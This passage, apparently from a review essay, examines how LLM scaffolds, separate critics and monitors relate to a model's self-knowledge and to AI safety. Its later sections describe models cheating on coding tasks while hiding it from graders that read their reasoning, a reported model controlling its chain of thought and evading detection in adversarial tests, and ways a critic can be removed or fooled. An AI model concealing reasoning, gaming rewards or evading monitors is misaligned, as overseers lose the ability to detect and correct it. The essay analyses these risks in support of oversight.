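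Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, make a similar distinction for brains. A group of neurons may represent the length of a line by their average firing rate. The variation between neurons then carries information about how reliable the estimate is. Shea and colleagues call this *metacognitive information*, which requires only that the variation correlate with reliability. It counts as a *metacognitive representation* if the brain uses it for control, such as by giving an unreliable estimate less weight. By the same standard, a probe that predicts errors from hidden states shows only that those states contain metacognitive information.

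### Removal, substitution and transfer

Three tests can help separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, though each has cases that are hard to interpret.

The *removal* test takes away the scaffold and measures what the model can still do. If an ability disappears, the scaffold was necessary, but most of the ability may still have come from the model. In *Self-Correction Bench*, leaving out the word "Wait" nearly halved models' accuracy on simple questions with a planted error, even though the word contains no information about the questions.

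The *substitution* test has another model do the judging. If the replacement does equally well, the task didn't require private information. But a replacement can also succeed because it is more capable, as Qwen did when it predicted Llama's mistakes better than Llama could. A fair test has to have each model judge the other.

The *transfer* test moves the model to a different scaffold. An ability that persists after the move is more likely to belong to the model, but it may persist only in part. GPT-5, for example, ranked code patches almost perfectly in a fresh context but less well when the patches appeared in its own turn. The result also depends on which scaffolds the researchers tried.

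### Three systems put to the tests

Suppose a Reflexion agent acts with one model while another model writes its notes. In the task with the mug and the lamp, the second model reads the record of the failed attempt and writes that the lamp is on desk 1. If we remove the note, the agent has to search again. The substitution has already taken place, and if the loop works as well as before, the notes didn't need anything private to the acting model. This wouldn't be surprising, because even in the original design a separate call wrote the note from a written record. (The same weights might re-create some of the activity behind the mistake when they read that record, so a note from the same model could still have a small advantage.)

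Any agent in that household could also use the note to find the lamp, because the useful part of the note describes a room and not the agent. The simulator and a hand-written rule detect this system's failures, and the system then acts on them. Its success is therefore no evidence that the acting model's weights carry information about the model's own errors.

The confidence scaffold by Cao and colleagues is harder to divide up, because the model supplies a score and a fitted classifier determines what the score means. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 to answers of which 60% are right, and 0.8 to answers of which 20% are right. A classifier fitted to known answers learns to convert 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.2. If $g$ is any strictly increasing conversion of this kind, then

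$$g(s_{\text{right}}) > g(s_{\text{wrong}}) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}},$$

so the AUROC stays the same. The model supplied all of the ranking, and the classifier supplied the calibration. Without the classifier, the model can still tell its better answers from its worse ones, but it rates answers that are usually wrong at 0.8. (Cao and colleagues' classifier combines two scores, so it can also change the ranking.)

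A different model might provide an equally useful score, since the scores mostly seemed to reflect how hard a problem was. The classifier probably wouldn't transfer, because a score of 0.8 from another model could mean something different. A new pairing would need its own set of problems with known answers.

A third kind of system contains an explicit description of itself. *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* (Kim, Islam and Goel, 2026) describes SAMI, a social agent that an online degree programme at Georgia Tech has used for ten semesters, with more than 11,000 users. Users often asked SAMI to revise what it had stored about them because an LLM had introduced an error or their circumstances had changed.

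SAMI's cognitive layer does its ordinary tasks. Its metacognitive layer consults a *Task–Method–Knowledge model*, which describes the agent's tasks, the methods it uses for them and the knowledge those methods need. Suppose a student writes that she grew up in Chicago, and SAMI records Chicago as her current home. When she complains, the metacognitive layer identifies the task that needs revision, updates the knowledge base and explains the change to her.

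The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include a test of this kind of architecture on 20 synthetic cases, based on real user data and misinterpretations from SAMI's deployment. The architecture completed the revision in 15 of them. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the completion rate is wide, from about 53% to 89%. The test also didn't compare the architecture with an LLM given only the complaint and the stored record.

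If we remove the self-description, the LLM can still converse, but the system loses its map of which task uses which knowledge. The map remains correct if we substitute another LLM and keep the same tasks and methods, but it becomes false if we transfer it to an agent with different tasks. This makes SAMI a better candidate than Reflexion for system-level self-knowledge, because the map is about that particular system. SAMI also fits Nelson and Narens's scheme, in which the meta level contains a model of the object level. But in my example, as in the requests that motivated the design, the user, rather than SAMI, notices the error, and the self-description then helps SAMI locate the fault.

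### Testing a model with no scaffold to help it

The removal test requires a way to measure what a model can do alone. Asking the model about itself is unreliable, because its training data are full of people describing their own minds. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) instead adapts experiments designed for animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a difficult trial.

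In Ackerman's *Delegate Game*, a model tries to maximise its team's score by either answering each question itself or passing it to a teammate. The questions cover science and general facts, in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. The model first learns how good the teammate is from feedback on the teammate's answers to 50 questions. If the model has access to its own uncertainty, it should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

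A model could also do well by recognising questions that look hard for anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled for features such as subject, length and human ratings of difficulty. With one such feature $z$, the *partial correlation* between being right ($x$) and choosing to answer ($y$) is

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

Suppose being right and choosing to answer have a correlation of 0.4, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with how easy the question looks. Controlling for how easy the question looks, the partial correlation is $(0.4 - 0.36)/0.64$, or about 0.06, so nearly all of the apparent self-knowledge would come from judging the question's difficulty.

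Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest partial correlation was 0.3. Many of the correlations were statistically significant, and newer models tended to do better. A more sensitive measure compared the choice to delegate with how widely the model had spread its probability over the options when it answered the same question earlier. That measure reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. The models therefore seem to use some internal signal of uncertainty, but only weakly.

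The models also used their self-knowledge badly when deciding which questions to delegate. Suppose a model gets half of the questions right and its teammate gets 60% right. If the model delegated only the questions it would get wrong, and the teammate got 60% of those right, the team would score 80%, compared with 60% for the teammate alone. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team ever outscored its better member, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions. Some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Others relied on misleading cues. For example, they delegated questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

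The *Second Chance Game* tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before, with a message that its answer was wrong, but it doesn't see the answer. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said and choose something else. Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a version in which the earlier answer had merely been "lost in transmission". If $c$ is the share of answers that change in the game and $c_0$ the share that change in the neutral version, the score is

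$$\frac{c - c_0}{1 - c_0}.$$

If 20% of answers change in the neutral version and 50% in the game, the score is 0.375. Perfect self-prediction would score 1, and the best models scored only about 0.5.

A model could raise its score without predicting its answer, for instance by picking an implausible option or behaving more randomly. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini) passed checks against these strategies on both sets of multiple-choice questions. They did not stand out in the same way in the Delegate Game, so judging how likely one is to be right and predicting what one would say may be separate skills.

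Ackerman acknowledges that the controls may not have removed every cue of difficulty, and that training may have taught some models which subjects they are bad at. The models are all from 2024 and 2025, and scores tended to rise with newer models, so current ones may do better.

A scaffold could easily win the Second Chance Game by saving the model's first answer and pasting it into the prompt. The model then wouldn't need to be able to predict itself. Would the system as a whole know what it had answered?

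### The case for counting the record as part of the knower

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, defend a view that would allow the answer to be yes. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. Inga has a normal memory. Both want to visit a museum on 53rd Street in New York. Inga remembers the address and Otto looks it up. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

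1. If a process outside the head does something that we would readily call cognitive had it happened inside the head, it is part of the person's cognitive process. (This is the *parity principle*.)
2. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the address was in her memory.
3. Otto's notebook plays the same role for him as Inga's memory does for her.
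4. So Otto also believed it before he looked, and part of that belief was in his notebook.

The third premise depends on how Otto uses the notebook. According to Schwengerer's *Extending Introspection*, Clark and Chalmers propose that the record must be consistently available, readily accessible and automatically endorsed. They also suggest that the person must have consciously endorsed it in the past, but they consider this condition debatable.

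A scaffold's memory can easily meet the conditions about access, because the scaffold can paste the record into every prompt. It is less certain that the model will automatically endorse the record. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Qwen2.5-72B rarely adopted a planted claim from its memory until the prompt included an instruction to treat the memory as true. If what belongs to a mind depends on endorsement, then whether the memory is part of the system's mind could depend largely on one sentence in a prompt.

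A critic fits the conditions worse than a memory does. Otto doesn't question his notebook, but a well-designed scaffold shouldn't make the generator accept every criticism without scrutiny. The more freely the generator can reject criticism, the less the critic resembles Otto's notebook, even though this may make the whole system more reliable.

Carter and Pritchard (2018), in *Extended Self-Knowledge*, apply the idea to self-knowledge. Their version of Otto records his beliefs, feelings and desires, and looks them up when he needs them. Philosophers usually consider self-knowledge special because it is direct, because other people normally accept what we say about our own minds, and because we get it by looking inward. Otto's knowledge seems to have none of these features, since he has to consult an object that anyone could read.

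Carter and Pritchard reply that this objection assumes *epistemic individualism*, the view that the processes behind knowledge lie entirely inside the person. They reject this view because knowledge can depend heavily on a person's surroundings. Someone in a trustworthy community can learn a fact mostly by taking another person's word for it. Someone who looks at the only real barn in an area full of convincing fakes may correctly judge that it is a barn without knowing that it is.

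If individualism is false, Otto's notebook can contribute to his self-knowledge. Carter and Pritchard argue that if he consults it as automatically as Inga consults her memory, his knowledge is as direct as hers and deserves the same authority. They also argue that introspection needn't be private. On a common account, it only has to produce judgements about one's own current mental states.

A Reflexion note does not easily meet the requirement about current mental life, because it describes an attempt by a call that has ended. It is closer to a diary entry about a past mistake than to introspection. Also, in the argument about Otto, the notebook is fully integrated with the rest of his thinking by stipulation, but for a scaffold this integration has to be shown.

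### Two objections and their replies

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object that being connected to a mind doesn't make something part of it. They joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Lassiter and Kagan (2013), in *The coupling-constitution fallacy*, describe the alleged mistake as inferring "x and y constitute z" from "x is coupled to y". They reject the charge against extended cognition.

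Clark also answered the objection in a 2006 paper. Defenders of his view can reply that the argument about Otto relies on the notebook's role, and that a connection alone wouldn't be enough. They can also reply that the larger system can think even if the pencil doesn't, just as a person can know where the museum is without any single neuron knowing it. But the objection is sound against careless claims about scaffolds. In a coding loop, a compiler is coupled to the generator and its error messages change what the loop does next, but it would be odd to conclude that the generator has insight into its own code. Similarly, a student who corrects an answer after a teacher marks it wrong has learned something, but the teacher supplied the evidence that the answer was wrong.

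The other objection is that reading about oneself in a record resembles learning about another person. A stranger who reads Otto's notebook can learn about Otto's beliefs in the same way as Otto and as reliably. According to Schwengerer, the philosopher Brie Gertler uses this symmetry to argue against extended beliefs altogether. Gertler considers the claim that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain more contentious than the claim that a calculator can be part of someone's thinking.

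Otto normally has better access to his notebook than anyone else, but Schwengerer considers this advantage accidental, because someone who followed Otto around could have the same access. Likewise, an agent may read its scaffold's log more often than its developers do, but they could read all of it too.

Schwengerer accepts the symmetry but still defends a special route to self-knowledge. He proposes that Otto follows this rule: if p is written in your notebook, believe that you believe that p. When Otto reads the museum's address, he automatically endorses it, so he now believes it, and his belief that he believes it is true. A stranger reading the notebook doesn't make Otto believe anything, so the rule guarantees a true belief about what Otto believes only when Otto himself uses it.

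This reply may work for beliefs, but it doesn't show an engineer that the original sentence, "This system knows when it is wrong," is true. The rule guarantees that Otto believes the address, even if the museum is on another street. Likewise, an agent that automatically endorses a note explaining its mistake will believe the explanation, whether or not it is right. The original sentence is a claim about errors, which authority over one's own beliefs can't establish. A philosopher could therefore accept the whole argument for extended self-knowledge and still require evidence that the system detects errors accurately.

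### One mind or several that cooperate

We could also think of a generator and a critic as two individuals sharing a task. Shea and colleagues propose that people can put their confidence into words because this helps them work together. Each person's brain can use its own signals of uncertainty without words, but it can't directly access the signals in someone else's. If two people disagree about what they saw, saying how sure they are lets them give more weight to the more reliable observer.

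Shea and colleagues also distinguish making confidence available from deciding what to do about it. In the scaffold by Cao and colleagues, the model makes its confidence available and the classifier does much of the deciding. This arrangement doesn't require a single mind that does both. Shea and colleagues' theory is about people, and they describe the evidence for it as limited.

They suggest an experiment that could also be run on scaffolds. If we block messages about confidence but allow messages about the task, joint performance should suffer. In a scaffold, a researcher could remove the scores and stated doubts from the text that passes between calls, leave the answers in place, and measure how much accuracy falls. Cao and colleagues removed individual scores in this way, but they tested too few questions for the results to be conclusive.

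Adams, a critic of the extended mind, allows that when people form an intention together, their knowledge of it may depend partly on what is in each other's heads, according to a review of the book *Extended Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

The number of individuals in a scaffold depends on what counts as an individual. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we interact with a "quasi-agent", which has something like beliefs and desires. He identifies it with a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this account concentrates on the mechanics of the interaction and largely avoids the question of experience.

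If Chalmers is right, a critic with a fresh context is a different quasi-agent from the generator, even if both use the same weights. What engineers call self-critique would be criticism of another quasi-agent's work. A review in the original conversation would be closer to self-assessment, and Khullar and colleagues found models most lenient in that setting. A Reflexion agent is a borderline case, because each attempt is a new conversation but starts with notes from earlier ones.

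### What a published claim should specify

We don't have to decide how many minds a scaffold contains in order to describe what it does. Ji and colleagues represent each decision that a system makes about its own work as

$$e_t = (z_t,\; a_t,\; h_t \to h_{t+1}),$$

where $z_t$ is the signal, $a_t$ the action it leads to, and $h_t \to h_{t+1}$ the change in the system's state. This is a useful start, but the same expression could describe a model that doubts its answer and a program that receives a compiler error. A claim that a system knows when it is wrong should therefore also specify:

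- the weights that produced the output, including the model's version
- the context in which the judgement took place, including whether the output appeared as the judge's own earlier turn
- the critic, if there was one, and whether it shared the generator's weights
- any outside signal, including known answers that someone used earlier to fit a classifier or choose a threshold
- the decision rule that turned a judgement into a retry, a revision or a stop.

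For Cao and colleagues' main experiment, such a claim might read: "Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its chances of solving each problem before attempting it and again when it answered. A classifier fitted to problems with known answers determined whether to retry, and a fresh call to the same model chose among the attempts." This is longer than "the model knows when it is wrong", but another researcher can see from it which parts to remove, replace or move to a different scaffold.

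## What separate self-assessment gains and costs for safety

Suppose an agent with access to a company's email prepares to send a confidential document to an outside address. A critic reads the message and objects that the recipient doesn't work for the company, so the scaffold blocks the message. An engineer can later read the objection, test the critic on other messages, or give the critic a rule that the agent's model wasn't trained on. Each of these advantages has a limit, and using a separate critic also adds risks.

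### Plans and criticism in plain text

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that agents are safer when people can read their goals and plans. They define a *language agent* as an LLM with a scaffold that stores goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in files. Their main example is a simulated town where an agent called Sam Moore wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking for votes. Anyone who opens his files can read that goal. They argue that a plan to seize power would also appear in an agent's files, so people or a less capable AI could find it and disable the agent.

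Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue that goals are easier to specify in words. Researchers who wanted a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over instead. A designer could tell a language agent to put the red bricks on the blue ones.

To estimate the benefit, they start from work by Carlsmith. He multiplies four probabilities (0.4, 0.65, 0.4 and 0.95) and gets about a 10% chance that people will catastrophically lose control of artificial general intelligence, if anyone develops it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that language agents might divide the first and third probabilities by ten and halve the second:

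$$0.04 \times 0.325 \times 0.04 \times 0.95 \approx 0.0005.$$

That is 0.05%. More modest reductions give 1.9%.

All three reductions assume that the sentences in the files govern what the agent does. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, and that the risk then stays at 10%. The overall risk is

$$0.9 \times 0.0005 + 0.1 \times 0.1 \approx 0.0105,$$

or about 1%, which is 20 times the first estimate. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the text is misleading.

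There is some evidence that a model's stated reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer. In a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes reasoned their way to an answer that the prompt had hinted at, without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that language agents wouldn't receive biased prompts, and report that they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4.

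The first reply doesn't suit reflection loops, because their prompts contain many hints. A reviser's prompt may include earlier answers, notes on past failures and a critic's suggestions, and any of these could influence its revision without appearing in its explanation. The second reply relies on an informal check of one model.

Using separate calls for critique and revision has an advantage over reasoning within a single call. The reviser has no access to the critic's internal states, so the critic can influence it only through the text of the critique. A log of that text is a complete record of what passed between them, but it doesn't show why the critic objected or whether the reviser used the objection. To test whether the critique matters, an engineer can remove it, as Bilal and colleagues did, or swap in one written for another draft, and compare the revisions.

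Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a similar point about a model that secretly develops its own goals. Its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it would have to store a long-term plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it. They add that the model has no reason to mislead because it isn't told that its outputs drive an agent. That premise no longer holds, because developers now train models on tasks that involve using tools and taking actions.

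A commenter on the version that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted to the Alignment Forum questions how much an agent can write down. People plan with beliefs in their heads as well as those on paper. A language agent that could use only its files might plan badly. If it also uses knowledge in its weights, which seems more realistic, the files are an incomplete record of what it relied on.

### Testing and replacing one part

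An engineer can test a separate critic without running the agent. If the email critic misses too many leaks, the engineer can replace it without changing the agent, which isn't possible with a critic trained into the generator.

A monitor's measured score may not hold in use. Khullar and colleagues found that testing on stored examples can overstate how well a monitor judges new output from its own model. The score can also become outdated when the generator changes.

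Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes a month, of which 80 are obvious and 20 are subtle. The critic catches 95% of the obvious ones and 40% of the subtle ones, or 84% overall. A better agent makes only 5 obvious mistakes but the same 20 subtle ones, so the critic now catches about 13 of the 25, or 51%. The system is safer because fewer mistakes get through (about 12 instead of 16), but anyone who still relies on the 84% figure will trust the critic too much.

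OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks showed new kinds of failure that evaluations before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. The monitoring could be added separately, but OpenAI also changed the model, so the account doesn't show how much the monitoring contributed.

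### A separate standard, applied to what the critic sees

A critic can apply rules that the generator's training didn't cover, such as a hospital's policy on patient records. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose a general check in which an older model such as GPT-4 could grade a more advanced model's plans for effectiveness and danger. If a plan failed, the scaffold would stop the agent and people would investigate the advanced model.

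They also suggest that an agent could act only if, say, ten instances of its model recommend the same plan. The instances have the same weights, so they are likely to share some mistakes. If their errors were independent, the rule would catch more bad plans but also block many good ones. With each instance recommending a good plan 95% of the time, all ten would do so only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the time.

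Even a strict critic can judge only what it receives. The email critic can't notice a leak if the scaffold shows it the message without the recipient's address. It has more evidence if it also sees the generator's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. In 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues helped write a paper that called such reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

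One concern is that a model might learn to control what it writes in its chain of thought. Evidence from early 2026 was reassuring. Researchers gave models rules about their reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the chain of thought. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the rules only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Most of the models tested stayed below 10%, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 36.1%.

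In one case, GPT-5.2 had to avoid the word "XOR". It used the word, wrote that it had broken the rule, and then used the word four more times. The model monitored its reasoning but failed to control it. OpenAI considered such results encouraging, because a model that can't steer its reasoning can't easily disguise it.

By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model controlled its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes avoided detection in tests where OpenAI pushed it to do so. OpenAI said that the findings came largely from such adversarial tests, and that it saw no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text.

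The overview also reports that Astra is better aligned, meaning that it more reliably respects restrictions and stays within its authorised task. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the number of flags depends on two things:

$$\text{flags} = \text{instances of misbehaviour} \times \text{share detected}.$$

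A drop in flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model has also become harder to monitor, because flags would halve if the model misbehaved half as often or if the monitor detected half as much of its misbehaviour. OpenAI has other evidence of better alignment, and a monitor that sees an agent's actions doesn't rely on the agent's reasoning alone.

Astra uses *looped transformers*, which run the same layers of a network repeatedly, so they can do more computation without writing any of it down. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), some safety experts were more worried about the precedent, fearing that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

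OpenAI's leaders later proposed shared capability limits, with safety requirements for any company that wanted to exceed them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the requirements at the first limit would focus on how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify who would enforce them.

### When a verdict becomes a reward

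Training a generator on a critic's verdicts can raise the scores the critic gives it while the quality of its output falls, as happened with reward models. If the critic also reads the chain of thought, the training may teach the generator to leave out evidence that the critic would penalize.

Suppose a model can attempt a coding task honestly for an average reward of 0.6, or cheat for a reward of 1 that falls to 0 if the grader catches it. The grader catches 90% of cheating when the reasoning mentions it, and 20% when it doesn't. The average rewards are:

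| What the model does | Grader reads the reasoning | Grader sees only the code |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When the grader reads the reasoning, the model gets the most reward by cheating without mentioning it. If the grader sees only the code, mentioning the cheating doesn't lower the reward, so training gives the model no reason to hide it. Cheating still gets more reward than honest work, however, so hiding the reasoning from the grader helps only if someone uses the evidence this preserves. A separate monitor could read the reasoning and flag cheating to engineers, who could repair the task. But if they kept retraining the model until the monitor stopped flagging cheating, they might select for cheating that it misses.

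OpenAI has adopted this separation as a guideline. In September 2026, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that under the guidelines, automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A live monitoring system would look for misaligned actions. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

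The rule is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that LLM graders had access to the chains of thought in some training of recent OpenAI models. Anthropic had made the same mistake. The review examines OpenAI's evidence that its error didn't damage monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

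A developer who follows the rule can't use a process reward model to score the chain of thought during training. They may therefore have to choose between using the reasoning to improve the model and keeping it as evidence about the model.

### Leaving the critic out

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can run every request through a critic, but if it publishes the weights, users can run the model without one.

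Unlike a separate critic, some safeguards are built into a model's weights. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists measures meant to keep dangerous knowledge or abilities out of a model, such as filtering its training data or making it unlearn specific facts. These measures aren't permanent, because someone with the weights could retrain the model to restore what was removed. But retraining takes data, computing power and some skill, none of which are needed to run the model without a critic.

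The two approaches can also depend on each other. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. The cautious behaviour is in the weights, but it depends on outside information about the user. Anyone who ran the same weights without that information would presumably get the less cautious behaviour.

A team might remove a critic without malice, just to save money. The critic costs money on every run and may seem useless for months if nothing serious goes wrong. The team can switch it off and the agent will keep doing its tasks, perhaps faster than before.

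### A loop that improves harmful work too

A retry loop can raise the success rate on a harmful task as well as a useful one. Suppose a model completes a harmful task in 5% of attempts, and a reliable test shows when it has succeeded. With ten independent attempts, its chance of success is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

Adding a safety critic that stops 90% of the runs that would have succeeded lowers the chance of success from 40% to 4%. An evaluator who tested only the bare model and the complete system would find rates of 5% and 4%, and would miss the 40% rate of the system with the retry loop but no safety critic. Testing "with and without the scaffold" is therefore not enough if the scaffold contains both parts. A capability test should include the parts that make the agent more effective and leave out the parts that restrain it. Further tests can then measure the effect of the restraints.

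The policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* already call for evaluations designed to draw out a model's full capabilities. If users could build a reflection loop that improves the model's performance, these evaluations should measure its effect. But evaluators can test only the loops they know about, and someone may invent a better one after the model's release.

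Persistence also creates more opportunities for accidents, as OpenAI observed with its long-running model. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking an unwanted action at each step, the chance of at least one is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. A critic that keeps sending back unfinished work makes runs longer, so it could improve the result while increasing the risk, unless something else in the system checks for harmful actions.

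Improving a model's own judgement can both help and harm safety. A model that compares a planned action with its instructions might notice that deleting a failing test isn't what the user wanted. It might also catch an unauthorised goal before saving it to memory. Making fewer errors that look plausible would make it more useful for safety research, where people can't easily check every argument. But the same skills would make it more capable at long tasks in general, and if its aims were bad, it would pursue them more consistently.

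The philosopher Inchul Yum extends this worry to alignment as a whole. He accepts that language agents would be easier to align, but argues that this would make them easier for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replies that many of the harms and benefits Yum lists, such as better surveillance and better cancer detection, would come from advances in AI anyway, so the argument should rest on how much language agents change the probability of each outcome. He also objects that Yum leaves out the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which the strategy is mainly meant to prevent.

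Kirk-Giannini is right about the comparison, but it doesn't settle the question. On the more modest estimate in his paper with Goldstein, language agents reduce the risk of such a catastrophe from 10% to 1.9%. If a catastrophe caused by misuse would be equally bad, language agents are a net benefit as long as they raise its probability by less than about 8 percentage points. Kirk-Giannini points out that Yum hasn't shown the increase would be larger than that, but he doesn't rule it out.

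### Who answers for a failure

Suppose the email agent leaks a document. The model wrote the message, the critic approved it, a developer had set the approval threshold, and the customer had switched off a second check, so all four contributed to the leak.

A leak requires both the agent and the critic to fail. If the agent attempts a leak on 4% of days and the critic misses a quarter of the attempts, leaks occur on 1% of days. Halving either figure would halve the leaks. The agent's team and the critic's team could each meet their own targets without anyone being responsible for the overall leak rate.

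OpenAI's training guidelines address this by making particular people responsible for the whole. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), several senior managers should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run should be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

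It also helps to store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, as the guidelines recommend. For the email leak, investigators could then check whether the critic had seen the recipient's address. They would need to examine the critic if it had seen the address, and the scaffold if it hadn't.

### Inside, separate or both

OpenAI's practice combines the two kinds of self-assessment. The company considers alignment training the main way to prevent misbehaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, the available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For likely violations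 of critical security boundaries, its teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This system gives a separate judge some evidence from inside the model that a critic reading only text doesn't have. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company uses several layers so that it depends less on any one of them.

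The table compares a generator that checks its work within its own call, a separate critic, and a system with both.

| | Inside the generator's call | Separate critic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | People can read only what the model writes, unless they have access to its internal states | People can read everything the critic received and wrote, but not why it reached its verdict | People can compare the two assessments |
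| Removal | Usually requires retraining | Anyone who runs the weights can leave it out | The built-in check remains without the critic |
| Shared failure | Likely, because the same weights and context produce the work and the check | Less likely with different weights, a fresh context or an outside signal | Both checks must miss the fault, but their errors may be correlated |
| Cost | Longer output, and possibly extra training | At least one more call per check | Both costs, plus work to resolve disagreements |

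Built-in safeguards matter more for a model with public weights, because the developer can't make anyone run a critic. A separate critic is easier to enforce and update when a company runs an agent on its own servers. Using both provides less protection if the developer trains the generator to satisfy the same critic that later checks it, because the generator may have learned to produce the faults that critic misses. A second critic not used in training would be a better final check.
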